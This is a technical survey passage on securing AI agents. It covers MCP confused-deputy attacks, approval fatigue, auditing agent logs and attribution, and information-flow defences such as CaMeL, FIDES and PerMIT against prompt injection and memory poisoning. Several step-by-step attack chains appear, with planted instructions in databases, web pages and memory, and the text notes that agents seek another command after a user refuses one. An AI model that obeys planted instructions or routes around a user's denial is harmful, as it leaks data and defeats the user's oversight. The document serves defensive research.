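A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate access on behalf of the wrong party. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance describes a confused-deputy attack in which the stale permission is a cookie in the user's browser. The deputy is an MCP proxy, a server that connects many clients to an outside service, such as online file storage. The proxy lets new clients register automatically, but it uses one fixed client ID of its own with that service.

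1. Alice connects her usual client through the proxy. The file service asks whether the proxy may access her files, and she agrees.
2. The file service stores a cookie in her browser that records her consent for the proxy's client ID.
3. Bob registers a client of his own with the proxy, giving a return address that he controls, and sends Alice a link that starts a login for it.
4. Alice clicks the link, and the proxy sends her browser on to the file service with the same client ID as before.
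5. The file service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen.
6. The proxy sends an authorisation code, which a client can exchange for a token, to Bob's address.
7. Bob exchanges the code and can now reach Alice's files through the proxy.

The file service had a correct record that Alice had accepted the proxy, but it couldn't detect that a different client was now connecting through it. Alice sees no consent screen in this attack, whereas in the earlier attack on her calendar she saw one but misunderstood it. OAuth's PKCE safeguard doesn't help, because it lets only the client that started a login redeem its code, and Bob's client started this one.

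To prevent this, the proxy must itself ask for the user's consent, separately for each client, before it sends the user to the outside service. It must keep a list of the clients each user has approved. For any other client, it must show a page with the client's name, the permissions requested and the return address. If it stores the user's answer in a cookie, that cookie must be valid for one client only. Bob's link would then open a consent page for a client Alice has never used, and the attack would fail unless she approved that client.

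Cloudflare, which hosts MCP servers, tells developers that they must build the consent page themselves if their server passes users on to another login service. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with automatic registration and found that 114 accepted any return address from an anonymous client, and 72 didn't show the address on the consent page. They didn't test the cookie attack itself, and their sample contains only servers they could register with. Still, the results suggest that an attacker could often complete step 3 easily, and that many users who see a consent page can't tell where their access is going.

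MCP has deprecated automatic registration of this kind, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

### Approval prompts that users stop reading

Most remedies for stale permissions involve asking the user again, which works only if the user reads the question. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever the agent had to ask for approval. If users approved half of those requests without reading them, asking again would stop only about half of the attacks counted as stopped.

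*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. All the reports involve damage, so they don't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

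A long record of approvals is poor evidence that the user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A host that turns ten quick approvals into a permanent rule could be relying on prompts the user never read. However, users who turn prompts off may still be monitoring the agent. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

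Asking less often can be safer if software limits what the agent can do without asking. A sandbox confines the agent to certain files and network addresses, so the host can skip prompts for actions that stay inside it. Anthropic reports that this reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). With fewer prompts, users have more time to consider each one. The protection depends on the sandbox's settings and doesn't cover remote tools that the agent is allowed to call, since they act outside the sandbox.

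The remaining prompts would be most useful for actions that the user can't reverse, such as payments, and for changes to something already approved. For changes, the host should show what is different, because a user who sees the same long description again is likely to approve it again. A refusal also needs to cover other commands that would do the same thing. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents look for another way to reach the goal after a user denies a request, so an agent that is refused permission to delete a folder with one command may delete it with another.

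## Auditing state built up over many turns

When permissions and approval prompts fail to stop a harmful action, someone has to work out what caused it. Suppose Alice's agent tries to pay a supplier at turn 40 but sends €4,000 to the wrong account. The false account number could have come from an email the agent read at turn 12, the summary the host made at turn 25, or a memory saved in another conversation last month.

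### The records an auditor needs

| Record | What it can settle | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The full model input at each turn, including summaries | Whether the model had the false number at turn 40, and when the number first appeared | The host, and sometimes the model provider |
| Tool calls and results | Which account the agent paid, and which tools returned the number | The host has all of them, each server only its own |
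| Memory reads and writes | Whether the number came from an earlier conversation | The memory system |
| Approvals | What Alice saw, what she agreed to and when | The host |
| Identities | Which user and which program made each request | The login service and the servers that checked the tokens |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions for an audit: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The paper also proves that one missing field can make a question unanswerable, however many events the log contains. If Alice's company requires approval for payments over €1,000 and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule.

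Gaps in agent logs seem to be common. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that ran existing agents' logs through an automatic policy checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

An auditor also needs to see failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. A log with only the final email would not show that the check had blocked an earlier version.

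### Why complete logs may not identify the cause

Each server logs only the calls made to it. The mail server has a record of the agent reading an email, and the bank's server has a valid payment request from Alice, but only the host can connect the two.

The host may have lost the connection as well. If it keeps only the current context, the email disappeared from its records when it summarised the conversation. Memory systems also merge and rewrite what they store. In another study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim during merging but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. If the false number entered memory last month, the evidence is in the log of a different conversation, which Alice may have deleted.

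Sometimes the cause isn't in any logged text. A model server can keep intermediate calculations from an abandoned line of work after the host has rolled the conversation back. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which these calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request.

Even a perfect transcript may show a false number in three places without showing which one caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. Asking the agent doesn't solve this, because a model can misreport what it read or why it acted.

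### Testing a cause by running the agent again

A more direct test is to remove an input, run the agent again and see whether it still makes the wrong payment. Let v(S) be the probability of the wrong payment when the history contains only the inputs in the set S. With n earlier inputs there are 2^n such sets. Running the agent once on every set for 40 inputs would take about 1.1 trillion reruns, or 35,000 years at one per second.

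Removing one input at a time takes only n reruns plus one with the full history, but it can mislead when inputs interact. Suppose the two suspected inputs are the email and the memory.

| Situation | v with neither | v with one | v with both | Effect of removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

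In the first situation, removing either input alone changes nothing, so neither appears to contribute. The Shapley value avoids this error by adding the inputs one by one in every possible order and averaging how much each raises v when added. But it gives the same answer in both situations, so an auditor who wants to know whether deleting the email would have prevented the payment still has to look at v itself.

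*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a program that reruns an agent from a chosen step, measures how the range of outcomes shifts, and estimates Shapley values for steps that interact. The tests used artificial examples with known causes, so they don't show how accurate the program is on real agents.

Reruns can also differ even when the history is unchanged, because models usually choose their output partly at random, so an auditor has to run each version many times. With 20 reruns of each version and a behavior that occurs about half the time, a difference in its rate of less than about 30 percentage points could easily be chance.

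For a restored run to match the original, the agent's environment must also be the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed script in place of a model and simulated tools that sometimes failed at random. They saved and restored 24 states, and each restored state's digest matched the original. The restored runs still diverged from the original in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Saving that position removed every difference.

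Restored copies of the same state always matched each other, so comparing only the copies would have missed the fault. The final score was also the same in every run. The experiment therefore shows that a replay can be wrong without anyone noticing, but it does not show that such errors change what a model-driven agent does.

Removing a message from the history doesn't undo changes the agent made outside the conversation because of it. If the agent copied the false number from the email into Alice's address book at turn 13, removing the email from the history at turn 40 leaves the number in the address book. The agent may then pay the wrong account again even without the email, which makes the email look harmless. To measure the email's full effect, the auditor has to restart from before turn 12, in a test environment where payments aren't real.

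Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to support any claim about the cause of an agent's behaviour with a rerun of this kind, or with an estimation method that reruns have validated. They also want researchers to measure how often unedited replays match the original. They found no such rate reported for any of the rerun methods they reviewed.

### Estimates from model probabilities

It is cheaper to calculate how likely a model would be to produce the action under different histories, without running the agent. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) reveals the history one part at a time. Each part c_i receives the score

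s_i = log p(y | c_1, …, c_i) − log p(y | c_1, …, c_(i−1))

where y is the action and p is the probability that the model assigns to it. A part that makes the payment much more likely gets a high score. The alternative is to remove each part from the full history and measure how far the probability falls.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods on 1,349 agent runs in which annotators had marked one main cause. The table shows how often each method ranked that cause first.

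| What the agent did | Adding parts in order | Removing one part |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the user's task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Took an unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refused an unsafe request | 15.4% | 69.7% |

For unsafe actions, removing one part found the cause in 85.2% of cases when the cause came immediately before the action, but in only 36.8% when it was further back. The lower figure is more relevant to Alice's case, because 28 turns separate the email from the payment. Most of the runs were also shorter than hers, averaging between 7 and 22 parts depending on the source. The marked causes are judgements made with the help of a language model and reviewed by people, so a high score means that the method agreed with the annotators, not that a rerun confirmed the cause.

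### The answer depends on the question

One action can have several explanations. A company rule may explain why Alice's agent asked for approval, while an email explains the account number. The system in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the auditor's question as input along with the history.

The system compares the agent's action with an alternative that lacks the detail in question, such as a payment with no particular account number. Three small open models estimate which earlier text most affects the choice between the two. If they disagree, a fourth model picks from their top candidates. The method doesn't require access to the model that acted, so it can be used even when a company offers that model only over the internet.

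On 1,041 test questions, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large commercial models tested. Results varied widely by type of question.

| Auditor's question | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
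| Where did a value in the call come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| What led to the unsafe behaviour? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

Where a false account number came from is a question of the third type, on which the new system did worst. In 73.3% of its errors on these questions, it chose a later mention of the value instead of the first. In Alice's case, it might point to the summary at turn 25 instead of the email. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better but still failed about a third of the time. The comparison didn't include today's strongest models.

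Both systems traced unsafe behaviour well, but on a test set built around planted prompt injections. An injected command may be easier to spot than a false number in an ordinary invoice. On Who&When, an older collection of failures by teams of agents, Liu and colleagues' system found the exact faulty step in only 23.8% of the automatically generated cases and 15.5% of the hand-made ones.

### Recording where text came from

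A host can avoid much of this guesswork by recording the origin of each piece of text whenever it moves. Shah and Kathrotia built software that does this at eight points, including when a tool result enters the context, when the host writes a summary or a memory, and when one agent delegates to another. Each record links the input text to the output text and lists any approval involved. Alice's auditor could then follow the links from the payment back through the summary to the email.

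The test used 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as a user's restriction missing from a summary or an old approval being reused.

| Records available | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Standard traces of the agent's steps | 10.8% |
| Log of tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full records, without the links between pieces of text | 48.3% |
| Full records | 98.3% |

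The researchers chose the faults themselves and designed the records to reveal those kinds of faults, so the 98.3% is probably much higher than an auditor would achieve after a real incident. The comparison is still useful because it shows what a tool log leaves out. Most of the planted faults happened inside the host, where no tool server could have recorded them.

The basic records are small and quick to write. Each took up about 500 bytes and typically took between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds to write. Checking whether a summary has kept a restriction in different words requires another model call, which is slower, and hostile text could also mislead that model.

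### Logs that list the wrong party

An auditor may know exactly what a request contained and still be wrong about who sent it. One cause is token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token issued for another service and forwards it to that service.

1. Alice's client obtains a token meant for her bank.
2. The client sends that token to the accounting server.
3. The accounting server forwards it to the bank with a payment request.
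4. The bank accepts the token and logs the request under the identity of Alice's client.

If the accounting server changed the account number, the bank's log shows Alice's client, not the accounting server, as the source. The accounting server's own log may not show which client called, because the server may be unable to read a token meant for the bank. The Model Context Protocol security guidance adds that a thief with a stolen token could use such a server as a relay.

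MCP forbids token passthrough, so the accounting server needs a separate token for the bank. The bank's log lists the accounting server, and the accounting server's log shows that the server acted for Alice. The auditor has to combine the two logs, but both are correct.

### Grouping requests without a session ID

Before July 2026, some operators used session IDs to group log entries. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that a team at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, first ran its MCP server without sessions. This worked well, but the team couldn't track which clients were making which calls, so it turned on session IDs for analytics.

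The session IDs did not reliably identify individual chats, because host applications differed in how long they kept a session. One chat could look like 40 separate visitors, and several chats could share one ID. Alexander advises operators to group entries by the authenticated user or by an identifier attached to each request.

MCP now has a standard place for such an identifier. Its proposal on trace context reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in the `_meta` field. These names come from existing web standards for following one operation through several systems. The `traceparent` value contains a trace ID that every request in the operation shares. If Alice's host uses one trace ID for the whole payment task, an auditor can search for it in the logs of both the mail server and the bank's server.

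However, clients don't have to send a trace ID, and a malicious client can send a false one. A trace also normally covers only one task, so it wouldn't connect the payment to a memory saved last month.

An auditor can match the conversation directly to the server's log using a state handle such as a `basket_id`, which, unlike a session ID, appears in both. This doesn't work if the host summarised the conversation, left out the handle and kept no earlier copy.

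Retries make counting harder because a client repeats an interrupted or paused request under a new number, so one payment can appear as two requests. Linking them in the log requires something else, such as a shared trace ID. A request number also doesn't identify a log entry by itself, because a client may now reuse a number once it has received the answer to the earlier request, and different clients often use the same numbers.

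Servers can now ask the user or model for something only while they are handling a client's request. This makes auditing simpler because the auditor can trace every such question back to a call.

### Checking headers before logging them

A gateway that logs calls from their HTTP headers alone will record the wrong tool if a client puts a false name in them. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires any server or gateway that processes the body of a request to reject the request if its headers don't match the body.

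A gateway that doesn't read the request body depends on the server to check that the headers match it. The gateway should first confirm that the request uses a protocol version that requires matching headers. Otherwise, as the Agentic AI Foundation warns, a client using version 2025-11-25 can bypass the gateway's rules with headers that nobody has compared with the body. Those false headers would also end up in the gateway's log.

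Servers can also have clients copy chosen tool arguments, such as a region or customer ID, into headers. This makes logs more useful but exposes the values to every system that records headers. The rules advise against copying passwords, tokens or personal data this way.

### The NSA's advice on logs and messages

In May 2026, two months before MCP dropped sessions, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance for organisations that use the protocol. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) reports that many implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational details. It recommends logging every tool and model call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. It also recommends sending these logs to the organisation's existing security monitoring, which can check for repeated requests, failed authorisation and unexpected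 tool calls.

A hash lets an auditor check whether a saved email is the one the agent received, but it can't recover an email that nobody saved. The NSA's list also doesn't mention summaries or memory writes. An organisation could find out when the false number first appeared if it logged the complete input of every model call. If it logged only tool calls, it would probably miss what happened inside the host.

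The NSA recommends that messages carry digital signatures, expiry times and data that lets the receiver recognise a repeated message. MCP relies on encryption between machines, which protects a message only while it travels. A signature stored with the message lets an auditor confirm later which program sent it and that nobody has changed it. The signature doesn't show why the model chose the action, so a payment caused by prompt injection would still carry a valid one.

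### What a hash-chained log proves

Audit records are useful only if nobody has altered them. In a hash-chained log, each record r_i has a hash that also depends on the one before:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

where H is a hash function, as before. If someone changes the account number in record 12, h_12 changes, and so does every later hash. An auditor who has a trustworthy copy of the latest hash can recompute the chain and detect the change. The same check reveals deleted or reordered records.

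Without a separate copy of the latest hash, the chain gives little protection against the log's own operator, who could alter record 12 and recalculate every hash after it. The operator could also delete the most recent records, and the shorter chain would still be valid. Nian and colleagues therefore rank signed logs above logs that are only hash-chained, because outsiders can verify a signature without relying on the system that produced the log. The operator must not control the signing key, or they could sign a false version. Some systems also publish hashes at intervals, which prevents anyone from rewriting older records without being detected.

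A hash chain doesn't show that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test in which one planted line of text, disguised as source information, caused a simple origin check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. A hash chain would have preserved that false origin. The remedy in that test was to link each result to the tool call that produced it and ignore any origin stated in the text. The log still misses actions that bypass the logging software, and an attacker may be able to flood it with irrelevant events.

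### Keeping records without keeping everything

The records that would explain Alice's payment include her emails, bank details and saved preferences. Keeping them for years gives an attacker more to steal, but deleting them early can make the payment impossible to explain. For example, OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default, which is too short if a false memory causes a payment months later.

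Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping identifiers and hashes in the log and the full text in a separate encrypted store with restricted access. If Alice asks for an email to be deleted, the operator can remove it from the store without breaking the hash chain. The log still shows that the agent read something at turn 12, but an auditor can no longer see what it was.

Ordinary hashes don't hide short or predictable data. Someone who suspects that a record contains a certain account number can hash that number and see whether the hashes match. The researchers therefore recommend keyed hashes, which nobody can test this way without the secret key.

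They also recommend keeping any conversation that contributed to a saved memory for as long as the memory exists. This would preserve the link between last month's conversation and today's payment. But if an agent never deleted a memory, the operator would have to keep the original conversation indefinitely, so a time limit on memories also limits how much private text the operator has to store.

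Full screenshots of a thousand steps can take up hundreds of megabytes or more, compared with about half a megabyte for a thousand text records. Screenshots may also show private information unrelated to the task. Operators can save only the part of the screen that the agent used, or black out personal details first, but either could remove hostile text that an auditor later needs to find.

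## Restricting actions by where the context came from

Some defences assume that hostile text will reach the context and that the model may follow it. The host records where each piece of text came from and checks these records before a tool runs. Code outside the model then blocks actions that text from that source shouldn't influence. This approach is called information-flow control. The records also help auditors afterwards.

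### Labels and the payment tool

In the simplest version, the host gives every input one of two labels, trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The symbol ⊔, called a join, combines two labels by keeping the more cautious one, so T ⊔ T = T but T ⊔ U = U. The context's label after turn t is

L(C_t) = L(C_(t−1)) ⊔ L(o_t)

where o_t is the text that enters at turn t. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the model's output the label of everything the model read, because software can't precisely trace which parts of the input affected it.

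Each tool has a rule about which labels it accepts. Suppose Alice's payment tool accepts only T.

| Turn | What enters the context | L(o_t) | L(C_t) | Can the agent pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's instructions and the tool descriptions | T | T | Yes |
| 1 | Alice asks the agent to pay the invoice in her mailbox | T | T | Yes |
| 2 | The text of the email | U | U | No |
| 3 | Alice writes "go ahead" | T | U | No |

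After turn 2, the host blocks any payment or asks Alice to approve it. This rule doesn't depend on the attacker's wording or on the model detecting anything wrong. It applies even when the attacker states a false account number as plain fact, which filters often miss.

The restriction also blocks the payment if the invoice is genuine. Alice's message at turn 3 is trusted, but it can't cancel the email's label. If she asks the agent at turn 30 to pay her rent to a saved account, the host blocks that too, because the email is still in the context. Labels only accumulate, so in a long conversation that includes a single web page or email, the agent can soon do little beyond reading and answering.

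Another kind of label limits who may receive data. It lists the people allowed to read a text, and the join keeps only those who appear on every list. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has also written. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply has the label

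{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the host won't send it to Marco without asking Alex. This prevents an accidental leak as well as an attack.

### Keeping the main context trusted

The main remedy is to keep untrusted text in a separate context. In the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a planning model can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. If Alice wants to send Bob a summary of three emails, the host stores the emails under a name such as `emails_1`. The planning model passes that name to the quarantined model, receives a name for the summary, and passes the summary's name to the mail tool. A hostile email can still corrupt the summary, but it can't add a recipient, because the planning model never reads the emails or the summary.

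Sometimes the planning model needs to know something about the text before choosing the next step. Suppose Alice wants a calendar entry only if one of the emails asks for a meeting. The host can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no, so an attacker controls only one bit. A choice from eight options carries at most three bits, which is still too little for a written instruction. Costa and colleagues record each value's type in its label, so a tool can accept an untrusted yes or no but refuse untrusted free text.

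A host can also start a fresh context for each task, which returns the label to T, but the agent then loses everything it learned in the old context. If the host carries over a summary, the summary keeps the old context's label, and the new context takes on that label too.

Finally, a person can read an untrusted text and declare it trusted. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the example of an email with ten tasks, each of which needs a restricted tool. Declaring the email trusted takes one decision, while approving the tool calls individually takes ten. However, if the user misses a hostile line among the tasks, that one decision marks that line as trusted too.

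### CaMeL and FIDES

Most current work builds on two designs from 2025. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the planning model writes a complete Python program from the user's request before it sees any data. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks which sources each value came from, and checks every tool call against the rules. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add new steps.

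FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It hides a tool result from the planning model only if showing it would make the context's label stricter. The model may open a hidden result, but its context then becomes untrusted. This lets FIDES attempt tasks that are difficult to plan in advance because later steps depend on what the agent finds.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The table shows successful attacks, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

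| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and rules only | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered much of the lost ability in three of the four areas. In travel, FIDES gained little because many tools were allowed to run in an untrusted context. GPT-4o also often mishandled the hidden values. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were intended, because in those tasks the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

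The zeros depend on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, but outside a benchmark, nobody has a list of the fields that attackers will use.

### Fewer questions for the user

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to label-based agents. An undefended agent appears to complete more tasks, but in practice many products ask the user before every important action. A fairer measure is how much an agent can do without asking the user.

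Prudentia, the successor to FIDES, shows the planning model the labels and rules so that it can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to release a text, so that the user doesn't have to approve each later call. The table shows the results on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini.

| Agent | Tasks completed without asking | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
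| Asks before every important action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels and rules only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

The researchers measured these figures without attacks. They also assumed that a person would refuse any harmful request, but a user who has stopped reading the prompts would not.

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use web browsers, attacks diverted the undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and website. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent. The benchmark suits this method unusually well because the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

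### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but its protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack.

1. The main agent asks a database agent for the applicants' details. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database.
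2. The main agent treats the result as untrusted and has its quarantined model summarise it.
3. It puts the summary into a written request to a notification agent.
4. The notification agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model reads the planted instruction.
5. It sends the summary to Julie and also emails it to the attacker.

Each agent followed its own rules, but the label disappeared between steps 3 and 4. To prevent this, multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and data keeps its label when it reaches the next agent.

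They used a multi-agent version of AgentDojo to measure attacks, and AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, to measure task completion. The figures are averages over five models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to Claude Fable 5.

| Protection | Successful attacks | Change in task completion, all five models | Change, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | −21.6 points | −13.4 points |
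| multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | −24.8 points | −14.3 points |

Stronger models lost less ability with CaMeL, but they also had less to gain on this benchmark. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of tests against Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5, compared with 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1. These figures alone aren't enough to judge whether CaMeL is worth a loss of 14 points, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test in which adaptive attacks succeeded against every leading model tested. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new attacks and found that very few succeeded against CaMeL, though agents using it again completed fewer tasks.

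Tasks that change while the agent is working are harder still. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tested versions of CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks.

### Labels that survive the end of a conversation

If the host forgets a label when it saves a memory, an attacker only has to wait for the next conversation. A saved record m therefore needs the label of the context it came from, and a new conversation that loads the record starts with

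L(C_0) = T ⊔ L(m)

According to Dash and colleagues, current agents have no robust way to track where stored entries came from. An attacker can make a document long enough to trigger compaction, so that its hostile text is still in the context when the agent writes the summary to memory.

In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues published PerMIT, which applies the separation of planning and reading to saved memory. They explain it with an example that spans two sessions.

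1. In session 1, the agent searches the web for the user's dentist, Dr Lee. One result contains a planted instruction to forward the user's saved files to an attacker.
2. The host stores the page as untrusted and gives the planning model only a placeholder for it. Any summary of the page is also untrusted.
3. In session 2, the user asks the agent to email Dr Lee's number to their sister. A quarantined model searches the memory, and the planning model receives another placeholder.
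4. The planning model calls the mail tool with the sister's address, which the user typed, and the placeholder as the message.
5. The host shows a reviewer the exact text behind the placeholder, its source and the user's request. The reviewer can be the user or another model.
6. If the text is the phone number, the reviewer accepts it, and the host saves a trusted copy for use with the mail tool. If it is the planted instruction, the reviewer rejects it and nothing is sent.

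### What the PerMIT theorems prove

The researchers prove two properties and used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the proofs for the single-user case. One of them, Action Integrity, means that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either text the user typed or a value the user approved, character for character, for that tool.

Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, ρ_1 and ρ_2, with the same starting point, typed messages and random choices. Their untrusted memories may differ in any way. If DT is the complete record of what the host displayed and what the reviewer decided, and Beh is everything the planning model did, then

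DT(ρ_1) = DT(ρ_2) ⟹ Beh(ρ_1) = Beh(ρ_2)

Hidden text can therefore affect the agent only through something the host displayed. An attack may still succeed, but only through a decision that someone can examine.

Both theorems assume that labels record the true source, that stored text never changes, and that the display is accurate. Action Integrity also assumes that an approval reflects what the user wants, so it doesn't protect a user whose reviewer makes a mistake. Lean checked a mathematical model of the system, not the software a company would run.

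PerMIT allows another form of stale authorisation because its approvals are less specific than a user might expect. It ties each one to a value and a tool, not to a task or to the other values in the call. Suppose Alice approves a payment of €50 to one account and later €4,000 to another. The agent could then pay €4,000 to the first account without asking, because she has already approved that amount and that account for the payment tool.

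PerMIT can also share records between users, and a record needs no further review once ten users have approved it. The researchers calculate that each attempt to get a hostile record approved this way has less than a 0.9% chance of success. The calculation assumes that honest reviewers catch 60% of hostile records and that the attacker controls only two accounts, a limit that would be hard to guarantee on an open service. The researchers have not checked this part in Lean.

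### PerMIT compared with shorter memory

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted email is stored in the agent's memory and is meant to make the agent leak private data later. Each cell shows the average score on seven tests of useful ability, followed by the share of attacks that succeeded. In the first three rows, the agent's memory is a searchable store of passages from earlier conversations.

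| Defence | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% / 0% | 73% / 10% | 68% / 80% | 99% / 20% |
| Entries limited to 80 characters | 75% / 0% | 69% / 20% | 56% / 10% | 83% / 30% |
| Two labels, no sending after untrusted text | 47% / 0% | 53% / 0% | 48% / 0% | 67% / 0% |
| No memory at all | 18% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 7% / 0% | 17% / 0% |
| PerMIT, model reviews its own requests | 93% / 0% | 88% / 0% | 91% / 0% | 83% / 0% |
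| PerMIT, reviewer accepts everything | 97% / 0% | 93% / 10% | 91% / 10% | 89% / 0% |

Limiting entries to 80 characters helped Kimi K2.5 a great deal but not GLM-5 or GPT-5.4. Each of those two had two more successes in 20 tests, which is probably chance. A short instruction and an email address fit easily into 80 characters, but many useful memories don't. When agents kept their memory as a list of notes, the limit reduced at least one of the seven abilities to zero on all four models.

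Deleting all memory stopped the attacks, but the agent could no longer use anything from earlier conversations. Deleting only old records would help less, because in the benchmark's original tests the attack was just as successful after 100 harmless sessions. Shortening the conversation context gives hostile text fewer turns in which to take effect, but the text can still work on the turn it arrives, and the agent may lose a restriction that the user set earlier.

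PerMIT performed well and no attacks succeeded when a model reviewed the requests, but part of this result comes from its search method, which often found stored information better than the other systems did. Attacks also rarely succeeded when the reviewer accepted everything, so the reviewer's decisions can't explain most of the protection. The attackers didn't adapt their texts to the reviewing models, and the researchers leave the effect of doing so as an open question. Models reviewing their own requests rejected 9% to 14% of the harmless ones, and two small models used as reviewers rejected 8% to 32%.

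### Wrong labels and hostile text from trusted sources

A host can protect the user only if its labels are right. In the Trojan Hippo tests, the two-label policy should have stopped every leak, but GLM-5 leaked data in four of 40 tests with two other kinds of memory. Jiang and colleagues found that the email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program, but the sending tool checked a different part. Supporters of labels can reply that this was an ordinary programming error, which a developer can find and fix once, while a model's tendency to follow hostile text has no such fix.

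Hostile text is harder to deal with when it comes from a source the host trusts. GitHub's MCP server can label files and issues from private projects as trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a private issue, the email becomes trusted too. Labelling each field by its author would help, but not if the employee is listed as the author of the pasted text.

CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia also treat tool descriptions as trusted, so they don't protect against tool poisoning. A host could label the descriptions from an unfamiliar server as untrusted, but every conversation would start with the label U, and the agent couldn't make a payment without approval. A user who wants an agent to act without approval therefore still has to choose servers carefully.

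### Harm without a forbidden tool call

An attacker may only want the agent to give a wrong answer, such as advice to buy a certain product or a summary that leaves out a complaint. A rule that checks only tool calls won't stop this. Costa and colleagues point out that a host can also check labels before it shows an answer. Blocking every answer based on a web page would make the agent useless for research, so a warning about the source is more practical, though the user still has to judge whether the answer is right.

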